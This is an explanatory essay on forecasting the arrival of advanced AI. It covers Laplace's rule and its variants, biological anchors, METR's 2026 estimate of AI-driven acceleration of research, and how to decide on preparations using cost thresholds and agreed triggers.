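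Distrust of confident denials is not evidence that advanced AI is near. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. It is also different from knowing that AI is close, as the history of fusion power shows. Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus forecast for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. This is the supplement's best evidence that forecasters have been too slow to update. Both revisions made the date earlier, which suggests that forecasters were underreacting to the evidence, though two revisions are not many.

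### Multiplying the obstacles

Some expert opinion supports the sceptics. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. If they are right, AGI probably needs a new method, but the survey does not show how long it would take to find one.

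Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* identifies learning on the job as a specific ability that models lack. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on their own. He was therefore doubtful about the short term, though very optimistic about the long term. His claim is more useful to forecasters than a general claim that breakthroughs are missing, because they can check whether models have started to learn on the job.

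The most detailed sceptical calculation comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They use "transformative AGI" for AI that can quickly learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and do them at human cost or less. They also require it to be in use on a large scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, each with a probability that assumes the others before it have been met:

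| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
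| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that multiplying so many almost guarantees a low answer. If every condition had an 80% chance, the product would still be only 11%. They say the method is fair as long as it leaves out no alternative routes and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions were met, and they believe they have met both requirements.

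The second requirement is hard to meet. Once people have invented the algorithms and fast learning, they would have AI to help them design cheaper chips and better robots. A forecaster who imagines today's engineers working on those problems without that help will give probabilities that are too low, and the error compounds with each step.

The need for breakthroughs also explains surprisingly little of the low estimate. The first two conditions, which cover the new ideas, have a combined probability of 24%. Conditions about costs, robots, factories, politics and disasters reduce it to 0.4%. The estimate is therefore a poor guide for someone worried about a few expensive systems that can outthink people, because its definition would count that outcome as a failure.

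### A probability for something that has never happened

If a new idea is needed, a forecaster still has to say how likely it is to come soon. The simplest method is a rule named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p of happening each year, and that a forecaster starts by treating all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each year without success makes the high values less plausible. After n such years, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p, which is her forecast for the next year, is

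1/(n + 2).

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years by 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/169 chance, or 0.6%, of a proof in the next year, and about 0.065% in the next 40 days. The Claude model that forecast a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days was close to this estimate, but the hypothesis was then proved.

The rule also has a technical flaw, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate with earthquakes. Suppose that a region has had none for ten years. If a forecaster counts this as one decade without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next decade is 33%. If she counts ten separate years, it is 48%. They remove the problem by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years becomes

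1/(1 + t/T).

This gives a 50% chance of success within another T years and a 25% chance within T/3 years. For the Riemann hypothesis, the chance would reach 50% in 2193.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule overestimates the chance of solving problems that people have good reason to think are hard. In its yearly form, it would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 50% chance of being proved in the first year. But correcting for this would have lowered the forecast for 2026, making it even less accurate. The larger mistake was to assume a constant yearly chance of success even though the amount of work on the problem changed.

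In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2023) set up a test of the rule on 206 mathematical conjectures. The rule's 90% confidence interval was 11 to 24 solutions in five years. One objection, raised in the online discussion *“All conjectures” is a pretty natural reference class*, was that the solutions would not be independent, so the experiment was closer to one observation than to 206. AI has since become a shared cause that makes all the conjectures more likely to be solved. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September 2026. If these include an eighth of Sempere's list, or about 26 conjectures, the total is already above the five-year range.

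### Counting effort instead of years

Tom Davidson developed a better version of Laplace's rule for Open Philanthropy in 2021, which he called semi-informative priors. After n failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1/(N + n),

where 1/N is the chance that the forecaster would have given the very first attempt. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. She can choose a larger N for a problem that looks hard, based on how long similar goals have taken. An attempt also need not be a year. It can be a fixed amount of research or computing, so that the forecast rises when people work harder. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which he meant as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at the technology in detail.

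Invented figures can illustrate how much it can matter whether a forecast counts work or calendar time. Suppose one mathematician had a one in 1,000 chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in the first year of work on it, and people had since put in a total of 4,000 years of work without success. If AI then does the equivalent of 500 years of work in 40 days, the chance of a proof in that time is 9%. If it does the equivalent of 5,000 years, the chance is 50%. A forecast based on calendar time would give 0.065% in both cases.

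Nobody knows how many years of human work Claude's contribution was worth, and some of it may have been work that no number of people would have done. But a forecaster in October 2026 had good reason to think that the effort going into famous mathematical problems had jumped. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* lists what Levent Alpöge had announced since July. He had found a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture with Claude, and in August he published further major results in geometry and fluid flow. He then worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. AI's recent record on famous problems was a better basis for a forecast than the 167 years in which people had failed to settle the hypothesis, although it could not have shown which problem would be solved next.

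### Waiting for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same mathematics to answer the sceptics. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that large language models will never become AGI and that AGI needs a new paradigm, or basic approach, then asks how big a change that would be. Critics of language models mostly accept deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which took its modern form around 2010, but think the field went wrong with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

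Alexander uses what he calls Lindy's law, the idea that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He expects an advance as large as deep learning in 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. These numbers match Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

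He considers two objections. The first is that researchers may already have found the easy paradigms. He replies that the research workforce has grown enough to make up for this, and that AI will soon add to it. The second is that new ideas take years to develop, since it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time was spent building up computing power, which could now be switched quickly to a new approach.

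Alexander is right that "a breakthrough is missing" does not imply "decades away", but his 25% estimate depends on one advance being enough. If two were needed in sequence, each with the same odds as the next transformer, the chance of getting both within three years would be only about 4%. He also bases the estimate on the age of the latest paradigm and ignores the longer gaps. On his own timeline, 43 years passed between the multi-layer neural networks of 1967 and modern deep learning.

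In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes makes the more extreme claim that a new paradigm might go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes acknowledges that his view is unusual and that language models developed very differently. If he is right, forecasters would get no warning from trends, but there is little evidence for such a low estimate.

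Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from extending the current trend. He expects AI companies to adopt a new paradigm when the old one stops improving, so that progress continues at roughly the same speed.

### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. She compared how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with how much developers could afford each year. She estimated the computation required from several comparisons with biology, including the computation a human brain performs and the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She estimated what developers could afford from their spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same result with less computation. She forecast that transformative AI would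 arrive in the 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. She was close on spending and prices, and so foresaw the huge investment in data centres. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI estimates the real improvement at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold.

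A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. If the required computation is R times what developers can use now, and effective computing power grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

log R / log g.

If the gap is a factor of 10¹², it would take about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the estimate from 22 years to about 13, so that figure accounts for nearly all the error.

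Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. She based it mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than that because the image task was narrow and easy to optimise. Later research found that the pace depends heavily on the task, and that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this.

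When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, since correcting a couple of numbers would have produced a forecast that looks very good six years later. But the corrected date has not yet been confirmed. It matches what many informed people now expect, and forecasters who know what answer seems reasonable tend to look for errors until they reach it.

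Measuring inputs also cannot show that more computation is all that advanced AI still needs. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible AI designs that is sure to contain a workable one and is small enough to search. Without such a description, even as much computation as all of evolution used might not be enough to find a workable design.

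The model's range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical, partly because it treated uncertain inputs as fixed numbers. Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, uses fewer of the inputs to draw the more cautious conclusion that, within a century, computing power would probably go from too little to run a model the size of a human brain to far more than enough. A forecaster can be confident of that without predicting a particular date.

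### When AI does the research

Cotra's worst error was about how fast researchers improve AI, and AI now does part of that work. Any forecast that assumes a steady pace of research may therefore underestimate future progress.

METR published the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI progress in November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

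This surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the remaining work limits the total. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

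1/((1 − f) + f/k).

If half the work becomes 12 times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would be only twice as fast. The speed of research would then depend on how quickly AI takes over the other half.

OpenAI's figures show that this process is uneven. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. But the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%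 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One researcher thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

OpenAI's results also showed much less acceleration. On its own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its speed, but it does not show that Anthropic is accelerating more than OpenAI, because the comparison covers different periods from METR's.

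METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on work that needs judgment. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders also have to trust METR's reading of the evidence it found most useful, because Anthropic removed most of that evidence in case it helped competitors go faster.

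If a forecaster thought advanced AI was ten years away at the old pace, it would be a little over five years away at 1.9 times that pace. METR considers a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible, which would put it about three to eight years away, not counting any uncertainty in the original ten-year estimate. The wait would be shorter if AI keeps taking over more of the research, and longer if the remaining work is hard to automate or computing power runs short. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists hard-to-automate work and limited computing power as possible constraints. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the review.

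### Deciding without a date

Governments and companies often need to know only whether the chance of advanced AI by a certain year is high enough to justify acting. If preparations cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth making when the chance of needing them exceeds C/L. For example, preparations that cost $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss are worth making if that chance is above 2%.

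The judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. This decision doesn't depend on which judge is right, because the whole range is well above the 2% threshold. It does depend on whether the probability is 10% or 0.4%, since those figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A decision-maker can therefore save effort by calculating the threshold first and then asking only whether the forecast is clearly above or below it. The same calculation can mislead if someone assumes an enormous loss with little evidence, since that would justify almost any expense.

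Acting too early can also be a mistake. A government that had built Clarke's crewed relay stations in 1950 would have wasted its money. Early rules for AI can address the wrong design or delay useful products. Acting too late may be worse if the harm is permanent. This favours starting early on measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or slow to complete, such as training safety researchers, and delaying expensive ones until there is more evidence.

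Planners can tie those expensive measures to triggers, which are observable events that they agree in advance to respond to with a particular action. Someone in the discussion of *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* describes a similar approach, in which they organized a report around a flowchart of possible pathways and responses instead of dates. Triggers also partly address Yudkowsky's problem, because people agree on what counts as an alarm before they see signs of danger. The Riemann hypothesis was a poor trigger despite its fame, because nobody had committed to doing anything when a proof appeared.

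Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger of this kind, a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and judgments about the acceleration have depended heavily on who measures it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR later found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading METR's November findings, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish such indicators, which would make it easier for outsiders to check them.

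A trigger also has to come early enough. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the trigger is likely to come one year before the danger, waiting for the trigger would probably make the safeguard two years late. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Some people might reasonably decide that most preparations can wait. Yudkowsky would ask them for a schedule of what to do and when to start, and would conclude that they were procrastinating if they didn't have one.
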